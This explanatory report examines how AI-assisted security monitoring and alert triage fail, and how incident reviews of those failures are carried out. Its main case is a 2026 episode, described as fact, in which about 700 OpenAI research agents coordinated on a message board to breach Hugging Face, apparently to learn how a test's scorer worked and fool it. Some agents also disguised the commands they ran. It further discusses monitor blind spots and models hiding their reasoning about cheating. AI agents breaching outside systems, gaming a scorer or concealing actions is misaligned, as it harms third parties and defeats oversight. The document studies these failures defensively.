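OpenAI's account describes AI tools being used for defence mainly in tests after the incident. One such tool is auto-review, a feature of the company's coding product, Codex. Before an agent takes an action that needs elevated permission, a second model examines the action and can block it or ask the user to confirm. OpenAI ran this reviewer on some of the incident's rollouts, which are full records of individual agents' runs. The company reports that, in preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions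 in each rollout tested.

The result suggests that a model can recognise many of these actions when shown them in real incident records rather than in an artificial exercise. But OpenAI doesn't say how many rollouts there were or how it chose them, and it reports no result for harmless runs. The test therefore gives some idea of recall on this incident but none of precision, since a reviewer that flagged every unusual action would have done equally well.

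It is hard for a monitor to avoid false alarms when hacking is the assigned task. OpenAI also says that its production safeguards would have flagged the high-risk output from ExploitGym as unsafe. That is probably true, but they would presumably also flag agents that were doing the test honestly, since the test requires working attacks. That is why OpenAI switches them off for such evaluations. To catch this incident, a monitor had to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else.

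OpenAI makes its strongest claim about chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an AI system reads a model's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. Before the incident, OpenAI had focused this monitoring on internal coding work rather than research runs like these. It has since extended the monitoring, and says the current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The first leak of production data came early on 11 July, so the page would have had to arrive by early 10 July. That timing is credible because the agents had been posting messages since 8 July, and the quotations that Wijk and colleagues published show agents writing quite openly about what they were doing.

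OpenAI does not describe the test behind the claim, so a reader cannot tell whether the company ran the whole monitoring system on the stored records in the order they were created or inferred the result from a smaller check. The company does say that hindsight has improved its ability to find this type of behaviour in past runs. If staff also used the incident to tune the live monitor, the monitor would be expected to catch that incident, and its success would be weaker evidence that it will catch the next one. The discussion of replay covers how to run such a test fairly.

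The number of false pages is also missing. Wijk and colleagues say that the July experiments launched at least tens of thousands of agents. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents in a week with no incident, and the monitor wrongly pages someone for 1% of them. The security team would receive 300 false pages, about 43 a day. After a few months of this, staff may start closing pages quickly, including one about a real incident.

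OpenAI's staff received a valid alert on 27 June but let the run continue. The company has since changed its rule so that teams should pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a flag is a false positive. This is an improvement because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but it may not help if responders treat "this is only the evaluation" as proof of a false positive. OpenAI is also writing escalation triggers that name specific behaviours, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Such a trigger would have applied in June.

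OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Its report leaves out what the on-call staff knew on 27 June, who else saw their advice and why news of the message board did not reach senior staff. Those facts would show whether the main weakness was training, workload or the procedure.

### What METR and Redwood could and could not check

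Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, which they estimated was worth about $400,000. They read a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' reasoning. From this material, they established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

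They also tested how complete the records were by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many individual records had gaps. In about 7% of the records, an agent had disguised which command it ran at least once. The cases they found were small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. Few incident reviews report this kind of check, and it gives readers a reason to trust the counts.

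Access to the agents' reasoning changed the account of their motive. Hugging Face could see from its logs which files the agents opened, but not why they wanted them. In its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it inferred that the agents expected to find the test's reference solutions on its platform and wanted to cheat. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the reasoning, agree that the agents wanted to cheat, but found that they already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

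The independent review contains almost nothing about the defender's tools because OpenAI and the reviewers agreed to leave them out. The scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's investigation, its planned fixes, and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which set off the alert of 19 July. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. These accounts therefore contain no outside confirmation that auto-review or the new monitoring would have caught the attack, and METR's involvement is not an endorsement of OpenAI's claims.

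OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review. The reviewers say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. This affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

The records were far too long to read, so the reviewers gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI's cyber filters hindered this work, as commercial filters had at Hugging Face, until OpenAI turned them off for the reviewers. The agents also made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. An agent that summarised a plainly malicious act did not make clear that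 the act was deceptive.

Wijk and colleagues tried to check the agents' work by hand but had to rely on it substantially. They saw no case of the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed one. They also say that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Both statements probably hold for Hugging Face's reconstruction too, yet the 16 July disclosure does not discuss errors in the AI's analysis.

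### A true alarm that users doubted, and a false one that spread

In the Hugging Face case, the tool's alert seems to have been right but slow to get attention. In the 3CX compromise of 2023, people saw the alerts quickly, but many did not believe them. Attackers had broken into 3CX, which makes business telephone software, and hidden malicious code in its desktop application. Customers received the code through a normal update that carried 3CX's valid digital signature. On 22 March, SentinelOne's security software, marketed as AI-based, began to flag the application for its behaviour.

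Administrators asked on 3CX's customer forum whether the alert was a false alarm. They had decent grounds to suspect one, since they knew the supplier and had long used the program. The doubt persisted until 29 March, when the security firm CrowdStrike publicly reported malicious activity from the application and SentinelOne published its own account. A valid signature shows that a file came from the supplier, but it offers no protection when an attacker has compromised the supplier. Reports of the same alert from many customers are as consistent with a widespread attack as with a false alarm.

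In April 2025, Microsoft had the opposite problem when a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, its business email service, sent legitimate messages from Gmail accounts to the junk folder. According to press reports of the incident notice, Microsoft explained that the messages resembled ones used in spam attacks, and it responded by reverting to an earlier version of the model. Rolling back is quick and easy to check, but it also loses whatever the newer version did better, and readers can't learn what that was from a short customer notice.

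False alarms of this kind can expose private data as well as waste time. In the same month, Microsoft's security tools wrongly flagged links to documents on Adobe's cloud service. ANY.RUN, which runs an online service for testing suspicious files and links, reported a sudden rise in uploads of these links. Many came from users of its free plan, which makes submissions public, and more than a thousand private business documents became visible to strangers. The users were following standard security training, which tells people to check a suspicious link before opening it.

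### The cases on the five points of loss

The table classifies each case by the five points at which a signal can be lost. No warning was lost in the Microsoft case, but the error occurred at the point where an attack can be misjudged.

| Case | What the tool did | Where the failure lay | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | LLM triage and correlation flagged the intrusion | Point 4: ranked too low, on noze's account | When the first alert fired, and whether the model or a paging rule set its rank |
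| OpenAI, 27 June 2026 | Monitoring flagged a port sweep | Point 5: staff investigated and let the run continue | Their reasons, and whether the tool used AI |
| OpenAI, 5 July 2026 | Monitoring raised an alert after an outage | Point 5, in part: staff repaired the service, but leaders did not know about the message board | Why the findings of 27 June did not reach them |
| OpenAI, 8–13 July 2026 | The AI monitor that reads agents' reasoning did not cover these runs | Point 2: recorded but not shown to the AI | Whether other tools raised alerts |
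| OpenAI, 19 July 2026 | Monitoring flagged unusual account activity | None: staff acted, after five and a half hours | Whether they could have stopped the runs sooner |
| 3CX, March 2023 | Endpoint software flagged real malware | Point 5: users took it for a false alarm | How many users overrode the warning |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | A mail filter flagged legitimate messages | Point 3: misjudged, as a false alarm | What the rollback cost in missed spam |

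The table has no row for Hugging Face's trouble with commercial models. The models' refusals slowed the investigation, but the team had already detected the attack.

Point 5 appears more often than any other, but the table can't show that people are usually the weakest part of the process, because some failures are easier for reviewers to find than others. An alert that somebody ignored leaves a time, a ticket and often a witness. If a model silently closed an alert as benign, or no sensor recorded the activity, there may be nothing to find. Four of the seven rows also come from one company in one month.

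### What case reports cannot show

A case report can prove that a particular failure is possible and show how it unfolded, but it can't show how often the failure happens. Suppose a triage tool faces 50 attacks in a year and stops 45 of them at the first alert. Five get through, and two of those do enough damage for the company to publish a review. The public record then contains two attacks, both missed. A much worse tool that stopped only 25 of the 50 attacks would have the same public record if only two of its misses led to a review.

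Published reviews can also be biased in the AI tool's favor. A company may be glad to report that its AI found an intruder, and a security vendor has a strong incentive to describe attacks that its product caught. But routine successes go unpublished, such as when a model correctly escalates a suspicious login and an analyst resets the password within hours. Without knowing how many cases are missing on each side, a reader cannot tell whether published reviews make AI triage look better or worse than it is.

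Hugging Face and OpenAI also have an interest in their conclusions. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, and its main advice to defenders is to keep one ready. OpenAI sells the product that contains auto-review, and reports that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both claims may well be correct. The Hugging Face advice is easier to assess because the company described a specific obstacle and how it worked around it. OpenAI's claim is hypothetical, and outsiders could check it only with access to the rollouts, the reviewer model and a set of harmless runs.

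Having several accounts of this incident helps establish the facts, but the incident is still atypical. OpenAI and Hugging Face independently matched the same stolen credentials, and Wijk and colleagues could correct the account of the agents' goal. However, the attacker was a large group of AI agents with an unusual goal, the victim was an AI company with the skill and hardware to run its own model, and the organization where the attack originated kept records of the agents' reasoning. A hospital or town council reviewing an ordinary ransomware attack will have no such skill, hardware or records, and may have only a closed ticket marked "benign" to work from.

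## Reconstructing the decision: records, replays and hindsight

A reviewer can learn the outcome of a triage decision from a closed ticket marked "benign", but not how the tool reached it. That requires a decision record of what went into the tool, what came out and what the analyst did next. A good record also lets the reviewer rerun the decision, and it helps with hindsight bias, since people who know that an attack succeeded are poor judges of what anyone should have seen beforehand.

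### What the SOC must have stored

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need after an incident involving an AI agent: logs of its inputs and outputs, documentation of the system, and details of the tools it used. The paper is mainly about agents that cause harm themselves, whereas a triage tool usually fails by letting someone else's attack through. The list still applies, but a triage review also needs a record of the person who acted on the output. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, records the approver's identity, the time and the prompt the approver saw. The prompt matters because the payroll analyst may have seen only the word "benign", with the evidence one click away.

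Many companies will log their AI tools in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does. The table compares the items a review needs with OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. A "span" is the log entry for one operation, such as a call to a model.

| Item | Use in the payroll case | Treatment in the conventions |
|---|---|---|
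| Model and exact version | Rerunning the same model | Name requested and name that responded, where available |
| Settings | Reproducing the degree of randomness | Recommended, or required where the request includes them |
| Instructions | Checking whether they favoured "benign" | Only if the company opts in |
| Evidence supplied or retrieved | Separating a missing log from a misjudgement | Only if the company opts in |
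| Tool calls | Finding which machine and hours the agent searched | Tool name recommended; arguments and results only by opting in |
| Output, with verdict and stated confidence | Checking each statement against the evidence | Only if the company opts in |
| What the analyst saw and did | Finding out whether the output misled them | Left to the ticket system |
| Times | Fixing what anyone could have known at 02:21 | Start and end of each operation |

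A company that kept OpenTelemetry's default settings would know which model answered and how long the answer was, but would have none of the text. The project leaves the content out by default because it is often large and sensitive. For production systems where this is a problem, it recommends storing the content separately, under its own access rules, with a reference in the log. That arrangement suits a SOC, because alerts contain personal data and sometimes live attack code. Both the requested and the responding model names are also worth keeping, because a request to "gpt-4" may be answered by "gpt-4-0613", and only the second name identifies the version. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page shows that the project has since moved these conventions to a separate repository, so a SOC should also note which edition it follows.

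Reviewers need the model's exact input because software often trims the data before the model receives it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) includes the full triage prompt of an experimental system. The model receives the last 25 events behind an alert, with the content of each cut to 400 characters. A reviewer who opens the same alert in the SIEM sees every event at full length, and could blame the model for missing a line it never received. The prompt also includes a reminder that suspicious-looking but legitimate activity is common, and mentions nightly backups and travel. This is sensible advice for reducing false alarms, but it might lead the model to dismiss a real attack in a doubtful case. Reviewers also need the rule for closing alerts. A benign verdict closes the alert at a stated confidence of 0.7 in one configuration and 0.9 in another, so a benign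 verdict at 0.8 would close it only in the first.

A full record lets a reviewer describe a misjudgement more precisely. Ezell and colleagues separate failures of observation, understanding, decision and execution, and stress that these labels describe an agent's behaviour without assuming a human-like mind. If the payroll tool mentioned the domain's bad reputation and then gave reasons to dismiss it, the tool did not overlook the evidence, so displaying the reputation more prominently would be a poor fix.

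Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish an action that appears in a log from one that an auditor can reconstruct. For example, an entry may show that the agent queried a database at 02:17 but omit the query and its result. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field nobody records, no other logging can show whether anyone followed it. If a procedure required analysts to open the raw traffic before accepting a benign verdict, but the ticket system did not record what they opened, the reviewer would have to rely on the analyst's memory. When a search is missing from the log, the agent may never have run it, or the logger may have dropped it.

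A record is also weak evidence if someone could have edited it. Nian and colleagues grade protection against editing from none, through logs that accept only additions, to chained entries (where changing one invalidates those after it) and digital signatures that outsiders can check. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is too little to justify leaving this out of a process that takes minutes.

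Storage time is a harder constraint. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. The payroll breach came to light after 19 days, which would leave 11 days to request a vendor's copy if it were kept for 30. If an intrusion stayed hidden for two months, that copy would already be gone. A SOC should therefore keep its own records, especially of closed alerts, because the missed attacks are among them.

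Formal standards for AI logging are close, but they may not settle what SOCs should log. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at the enquiry stage. Both relate to Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires automatic logging in high-risk AI systems. A triage tool may well not count as high-risk.

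### Replaying the decision step by step

Replay means repeating the decision with the original model or another one, using the evidence as it stood at the time. A fair replay of the payroll alert would go as follows.

1. Freeze the evidence at 02:21. The laptop first connected at 02:14 and then every ten minutes, so when the analyst closed the alert there had been exactly one connection. The ten-minute rhythm that stands out in the investigators' timeline did not exist yet. The reviewer must freeze outside lookups too, because a reputation service may now list the domain as a result of this very incident. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes "mock replay" for testing agents, and in a replay of that kind stored answers can stand in for live tools. If the agent makes a search that it did not make the first time, the reviewer needs a frozen copy of the logs to answer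 it.
2. Run the same model version many times with the same instructions and settings. Count the runs that would have escalated the alert under the closing rule then in force, since two runs can both give "benign" while only one is confident enough to close.
3. Change one thing, then repeat the runs. It can be the evidence, the instructions or the model, but changing two at once leaves the reviewer unable to tell which one mattered.
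4. Replay harmless alerts from the same period under each change to count the false alarms, a figure missing from OpenAI's published tests of its monitors.

A replay should also give the tool the records in their original order. If a model receives three weeks of logs at once, it can use an event from day 19 to interpret one from day 1, which nobody on shift at the time could have done.

### Why a single rerun proves little

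LLMs normally choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often models that grade other models' answers reversed their verdicts on repeated trials. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 13.3% and GPT-4.1-mini 13.9%. At 0, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, but GPT-4.1-mini was still inconsistent on 7 of 29 questions, with a flip rate of 50% on one. These percentages do not carry over to triage, which is a different task, or to newer models. But verdicts on most questions were stable while a few were close to random, and a disputed alert could easily be one of the unstable cases.

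Some models do not let users set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran the same task three times with GPT-5 because its temperature could not be set. Overall success stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. A stable average is less useful to a reviewer who has to explain one alert than to someone buying a tool.

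Agents can vary more between runs because they make many choices in a row. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on LLM tools that probe systems for weaknesses, describes two customers who reran a scan on unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. It also gives a bound: if each choice recurs with probability at most κ, two runs of L choices are identical with probability at most κ^L. With κ = 0.98 and 30 choices, that limit is about 55%. Different choices can still lead to the same verdict, so a reviewer should count verdicts first and then look at which searches each run made.

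Now suppose the reviewer replays the payroll alert 20 times with nothing changed, and the tool flags it in 14 of them. The estimated flag rate is 70%. Wilson's method, which works well for small samples, gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p = 0.70, n = 20 and z = 1.96. The interval runs from about 48% to 85%, which means the tool would stay silent on this alert in somewhere between 15% and 52% of runs. The original silence may therefore have been chance. There may be no special fault in that one run to find, and a reviewer who insists on finding one will probably settle on a coincidence.

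The tool is still inadequate as the only safeguard if it misses this alert three times in ten. Running it three times and escalating on any flag would catch the alert in about 97% of cases (1 − 0.3³) if the runs are independent, but would also raise more false alarms. If the tool had flagged none of the 20 replays, the interval would run from 0% to about 16%, and the reviewer could reasonably treat the miss as systematic. More replays would narrow the interval, with 140 flags in 200 giving about 63% to 76%.

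Chance also makes any fix look better than it is when someone tests it only on past misses. If a tool has a 70% chance of flagging each of 100 attacks, it will miss about 30. If reviewers replay those 30 with no changes, the tool will flag about 21. A vendor who installed an update before the replay could report in good faith that the new version catches 70% of the attacks the old one missed, even though the update did nothing. To measure the update's effect, reviewers have to run the same replays on the unchanged version.

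Small samples also make comparisons difficult. If the reviewer extends the file to 03:00, by which time the laptop had connected five times, the tool might flag the alert in 19 of 20 runs instead of 14. Even if the extra evidence made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in about 9% of such comparisons (by Fisher's exact test). If the tool flagged the alert in 95 of 100 runs instead of 70, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. The fix would then be to have the same model re-examine closed alerts after about 40 minutes.

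The reviewer could also remove an instruction about harmless activity, or change only the model. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* found that models differed substantially on identical prompts. But a SOC may have spent several months tuning its prompt to the old model, which would put the new one at a disadvantage.

### Retired models, and models that know the ending

The vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time of the review. Ezell and colleagues point out that rebuilding an incident can require the same version in the same runtime environment. Reviewers can replay the attack on the successor to find out whether today's tool would catch it, but not why the old one missed it.

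An open-weight model is easier to preserve than a hosted one, because the SOC can keep the model file and the software that ran it. With a hosted model, the SOC has to prepare in advance, for example by running every hundredth closed alert five times on the same day and storing all five answers. If the vendor later retires that version, the SOC will still know how much the model's verdicts varied, though the sample probably won't include the alert that turned out to matter.

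A newer model may also have been trained on accounts of the incident. Hugging Face's technical timeline has been public since 27 July 2026, and a model trained on it might recognise the attack from the timeline rather than detect it from the evidence. Reviewers can replace the names, domains and dates with invented ones, switch off web search, and ask the model in a separate session whether it knows the case. These precautions can fail. A distinctive sequence of actions can identify an incident without any names, and a careless substitution may destroy a real clue, such as a domain one letter away from a bank's. Incidents that were never made public are better tests, and most SOCs have many of them.

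### Asking the model why

In a new session, the model has no access to the computation that led it to choose "benign". Asking it to explain the choice would be much quicker than reconstructing the decision, but it can only produce a plausible account from whatever part of the record it receives, much as an outsider would.

For example, Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

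Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is better evidence, because it can affect the answer, but it can also leave things out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints into test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR used hints that a model could exploit only by working through them, and reported that the written reasoning almost always showed the hint being used.

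For triage, this suggests that written reasoning is more useful for long investigations than for quick impressions. A model that had to compare three logs will probably have written the comparison down. But if it leaned towards "benign" because the rule had a harmless-sounding name, the reasoning may not mention the name. Training can make the problem worse. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide it.

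Documents from 2026 disagree about whether to keep such reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to log it, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out because it varies between models and versions, raises privacy concerns, and the provider may forbid customers to log it. Keeping the reasoning seems the better choice where the contract allows, since it can supply leads that nothing else does, though investigators still need to check them. It supplied such leads for Wijk and colleagues in the Hugging Face case.

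The payroll tool attributed the traffic to a video-calling program. A reviewer can test that explanation by replacing the program's installation record with a neutral one and rerunning the alert repeatedly. If the share of runs that flag the alert rises from 14 in 20 to nearly all, the program probably did influence the verdict. If it stays at about 14 in 20, the explanation was plausible but probably had little to do with the verdict.

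The same check applies to tools sold as auditable. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, had an LLM write explanations of 10 to 15 steps for past alerts. An algorithm kept the three to five steps that most affected the probability of the correct label, and the researchers trained smaller models to write similar bullet points followed by a verdict. They report 94.2% accuracy in grading risk, but that figure measures the verdicts, not the bullet points. The bullet points are short enough for an analyst to read, but the smaller models learned to write them from another model's explanations, so a reviewer should treat them as claims to test.

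### Judging after the outcome is known

Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) showed that people judge an outcome to have been more likely once they know it happened. Participants read a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory 34% on average. Those told that the British had won gave it 57%, although Fischhoff had asked them to judge from the passage. Participants falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among those told nothing. In a further experiment, he asked informed participants to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and they still overestimated what they would have known. Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough.

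Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied a related error in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In five studies, students judged other people's decisions about medical treatment or gambles. One case was a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. In some descriptions the patient recovered and in others the patient died, but the surgeon had the same information in both. Students rated the thinking behind the decision as better when the outcome was good. The students who were asked generally agreed that outcomes should not count, but their ratings still showed the effect.

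Reviewers of the payroll case could make both errors. Those with hindsight bias would consider the attack obvious at 02:21, and might even cite the ten-minute rhythm, which had not begun by then. Those with outcome bias could accept that the evidence was thin and still call the analyst careless because the payroll server ended up encrypted. They would not have criticized the same seven minutes of work if the program really had caused the traffic.

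An AI tool's output gives reviewers something else to judge a decision by. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues gave about 1,300 adults a fictional malpractice case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer and the patient was harmed. In the brain bleed case, the radiologist made the same mistake on the same scan each time, but 73% of the mock jurors sided with the patient when AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% when AI had missed it too.

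It was reasonable for jurors to treat overriding a warning differently from never having had one. But how much a warning should count depends on how often the tool is wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a version of the case in which AI had also missed the bleed. Support for the patient fell from half to one-third among jurors who were told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its "all clear" results that are wrong.

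The equivalent figure for a triage tool is the share of closed alerts that were attacks. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, it was 2 in 9,483, or about 0.02%. That number helps a reviewer understand why an analyst trusted the word "benign". It can also make that trust look more justified than it was. Even a tool that closed every alert unread would have a rate of only 0.2%, so reviewers need to consider recall as well.

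How the person used the AI also mattered to jurors. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a follow-up with 282 participants in which AI always flagged the scan and the radiologist always missed the bleed. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after AI had flagged it. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI result. The article calls the first group "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist, but the difference between these figures is about 40%. Jurors gave credit for visible care, even though the extra reading didn't help the patient. SOC reviewers might similarly mistake a ticket full of notes for a good decision.

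### Rating the frozen file first

If knowing the outcome distorts judgement and people cannot set it aside on request, reviewers should give their ratings before they learn it. Someone who will not be rating uses the frozen file to present the payroll alert exactly as it stood at 02:21, and mixes it with perhaps nine other closed alerts from the same week. If reviewers saw only the payroll alert, they could infer the outcome, because teams don't convene reviews over alerts that turned out to be harmless.

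Each rater decides whether to close or escalate each alert, estimates the probability of an attack and notes what else they would look up. They do this first without the tool's verdict and then with it, which also gives some indication of how strongly the verdict influences people. They learn what happened only after submitting their ratings.

If three of five raters also close the payroll alert, singling out the analyst would be hard to justify, and reviewers should examine the evidence and the procedure. Five people are too few to estimate how often analysts would close it (the 95% interval is about 23% to 88%), but enough to show that competent colleagues disagree. If all five escalate it immediately, reviewers have a better reason to ask what went wrong that night.

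Medical research suggests how much bias reviewers could avoid by rating decisions without knowing the outcome. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to assess cases that were identical except for whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. This is good evidence that blind rating leads to fairer judgements, but the study did not test whether fairer judgements lead to better fixes.

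In a small SOC, everyone will know about the ransomware, and probably which laptop it came from. The team could remove names and secrets from its files and exchange them with another organisation for review, or have staff who joined after the incident review them. If neither is possible, each reviewer can write down the best case for closing the alert before the discussion starts. This is weaker than blinding, but it takes only ten minutes.

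### Using an LLM to write the review

An LLM can read the logs faster than any reviewer, so some teams will want it to write the review as well. *Automated Post-Incident Policy Gap Analysis via Threat-Informed Evidence Mapping* (Oh, Yong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates much of the review. One agent reads the logs, another matches the behaviour to a catalogue of attack techniques, and others retrieve the organisation's security policies and look for gaps. Each finding cites the log entries and policy clauses behind it, so that a person can check the finding.

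The system correctly identified the attack, in which someone guessed passwords until one worked. However, the researchers tested only one simulated case with one model, GPT-4o, and a simple rule can catch the same pattern. They set out to show feasibility and did not measure accuracy or time saved. The system's recommendations also need checking against current guidance, even when they cite a policy accurately. It listed infrequent password changes as a weakness because the baseline policy called for more frequent ones, but NIST's own password guidance has advised against routine forced changes since 2017.

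Kramer and colleagues found errors in AI-written analyses of real incidents, as did METR's reviewers, which is another reason to treat such analyses with care. Using the same model for triage and review adds a risk, because the model may misread the same evidence the same way twice.

It is safer to have an LLM propose causes for people to test than to have it write the report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), which describes incident analysis in AI safety as still "nascent", mentions work by Mylius in which language models suggested candidate causes for a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the conditions that produced it. A reviewer could check some of those candidates by replay and rule out a wrong one after a few runs, but an error in a finished report may go unchallenged for years.

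If a team lets an LLM write the draft, it can estimate the error rate itself by checking a sample. Suppose the draft contains 120 factual statements, and a reviewer checks 40 of them at random against the logs and finds two wrong. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 17%, so the full draft could contain between two and about 20 errors. The team should then check every statement that supports a conclusion.

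Checking the draft's statements cannot reveal what it left out. To find omissions, someone has to list the ten or so most important events from the logs before reading the draft, then look for each of them in it. The model should also write its timeline up to 02:21 from the frozen file alone. If its input mentions the ransomware from the start, it may well write that the warning signs were clear.

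## Tests of triage systems: why they miss attacks

Replaying a disputed alert shows how a tool behaves on that alert, but not how often such tools miss attacks or what usually goes wrong when they do. To count misses, researchers need alerts whose true cause they already know, so they use recorded or staged attacks. ALERT-BENCH, the test that Tsegai and colleagues built, is especially useful to reviewers because it records every search an agent made before closing an alert.

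### Five ways to investigate the same alerts

The researchers took a public set of recorded logs with labelled attack events and fed them in time order into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. Wazuh's rules raised alerts on both attacks and routine activity. Each agent started with a single alert and had to find all other evidence itself. It could look up related alerts, search for an address or user name, count alerts over a period, look for spikes and rare combinations, and match a machine's identifier to its name. It then closed or escalated the alert without seeing the label.

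All five approaches used the same tools and the same model, the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. The sample held 225 attack alerts and 1,022 harmless ones. The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine below follow from other figures in the paper.

| Approach | Procedure | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after seeing the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
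| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed the most.

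The five approaches often missed different attacks. Of the 225 attacks, all five caught only 32 and all five missed 26. Escalating every alert that at least one approach flagged would have caught 199 attacks but also produced 143 false alarms. Most of the attacks were therefore detectable with this model and these logs, so a reviewer should be cautious about concluding from one miss that the evidence was too weak.

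### Why the agents closed real attacks

The verdicts depended heavily on whether the searches returned any records. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. The agents closed nearly all harmless alerts in either case, so finding records changed the closure rate for those alerts by at most 2.8 percentage points.

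The agents treated an empty search as a reason to close an alert, even though finding nothing did not make an attack any less likely. Across the five approaches, agents that had found no records correctly closed 937 harmless alerts and wrongly closed 211 attacks. Closing an alert after an empty search looks safe because it is usually right, but attacks made up 18.4% of those closures, almost the same as their share of the whole sample (18.0%).

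This is an association, and attacks that leave few traces may be harder both to search for and to judge. But one comparison suggests that the searches themselves mattered. On the 120 attack alerts for which both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79, a similar number. ReAct did worse overall partly because it ended up with no records much more often. Empty searches cannot explain every miss, though, because in 391 of the 602 misses the agent had found at least one record.

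The agents also did not search more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one, although closing it ends the investigation. ReAct averaged 0.92 productive searches before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation, and three of the other four approaches showed the same pattern.

Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. With Self-Refine, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but spoiled 79 right ones, mostly by escalating harmless alerts. With Chain-of-Verification, it corrected 25 and spoiled 132, and the number of attacks caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had retrieved no new records and was reinterpreting the same material with its earlier reasoning still in view. A vendor who offers "the model now double-checks itself" as the fix for a missed attack should have to show that the check corrects more decisions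 than it spoils.

### How AIDA cut the miss rate to 3.1%

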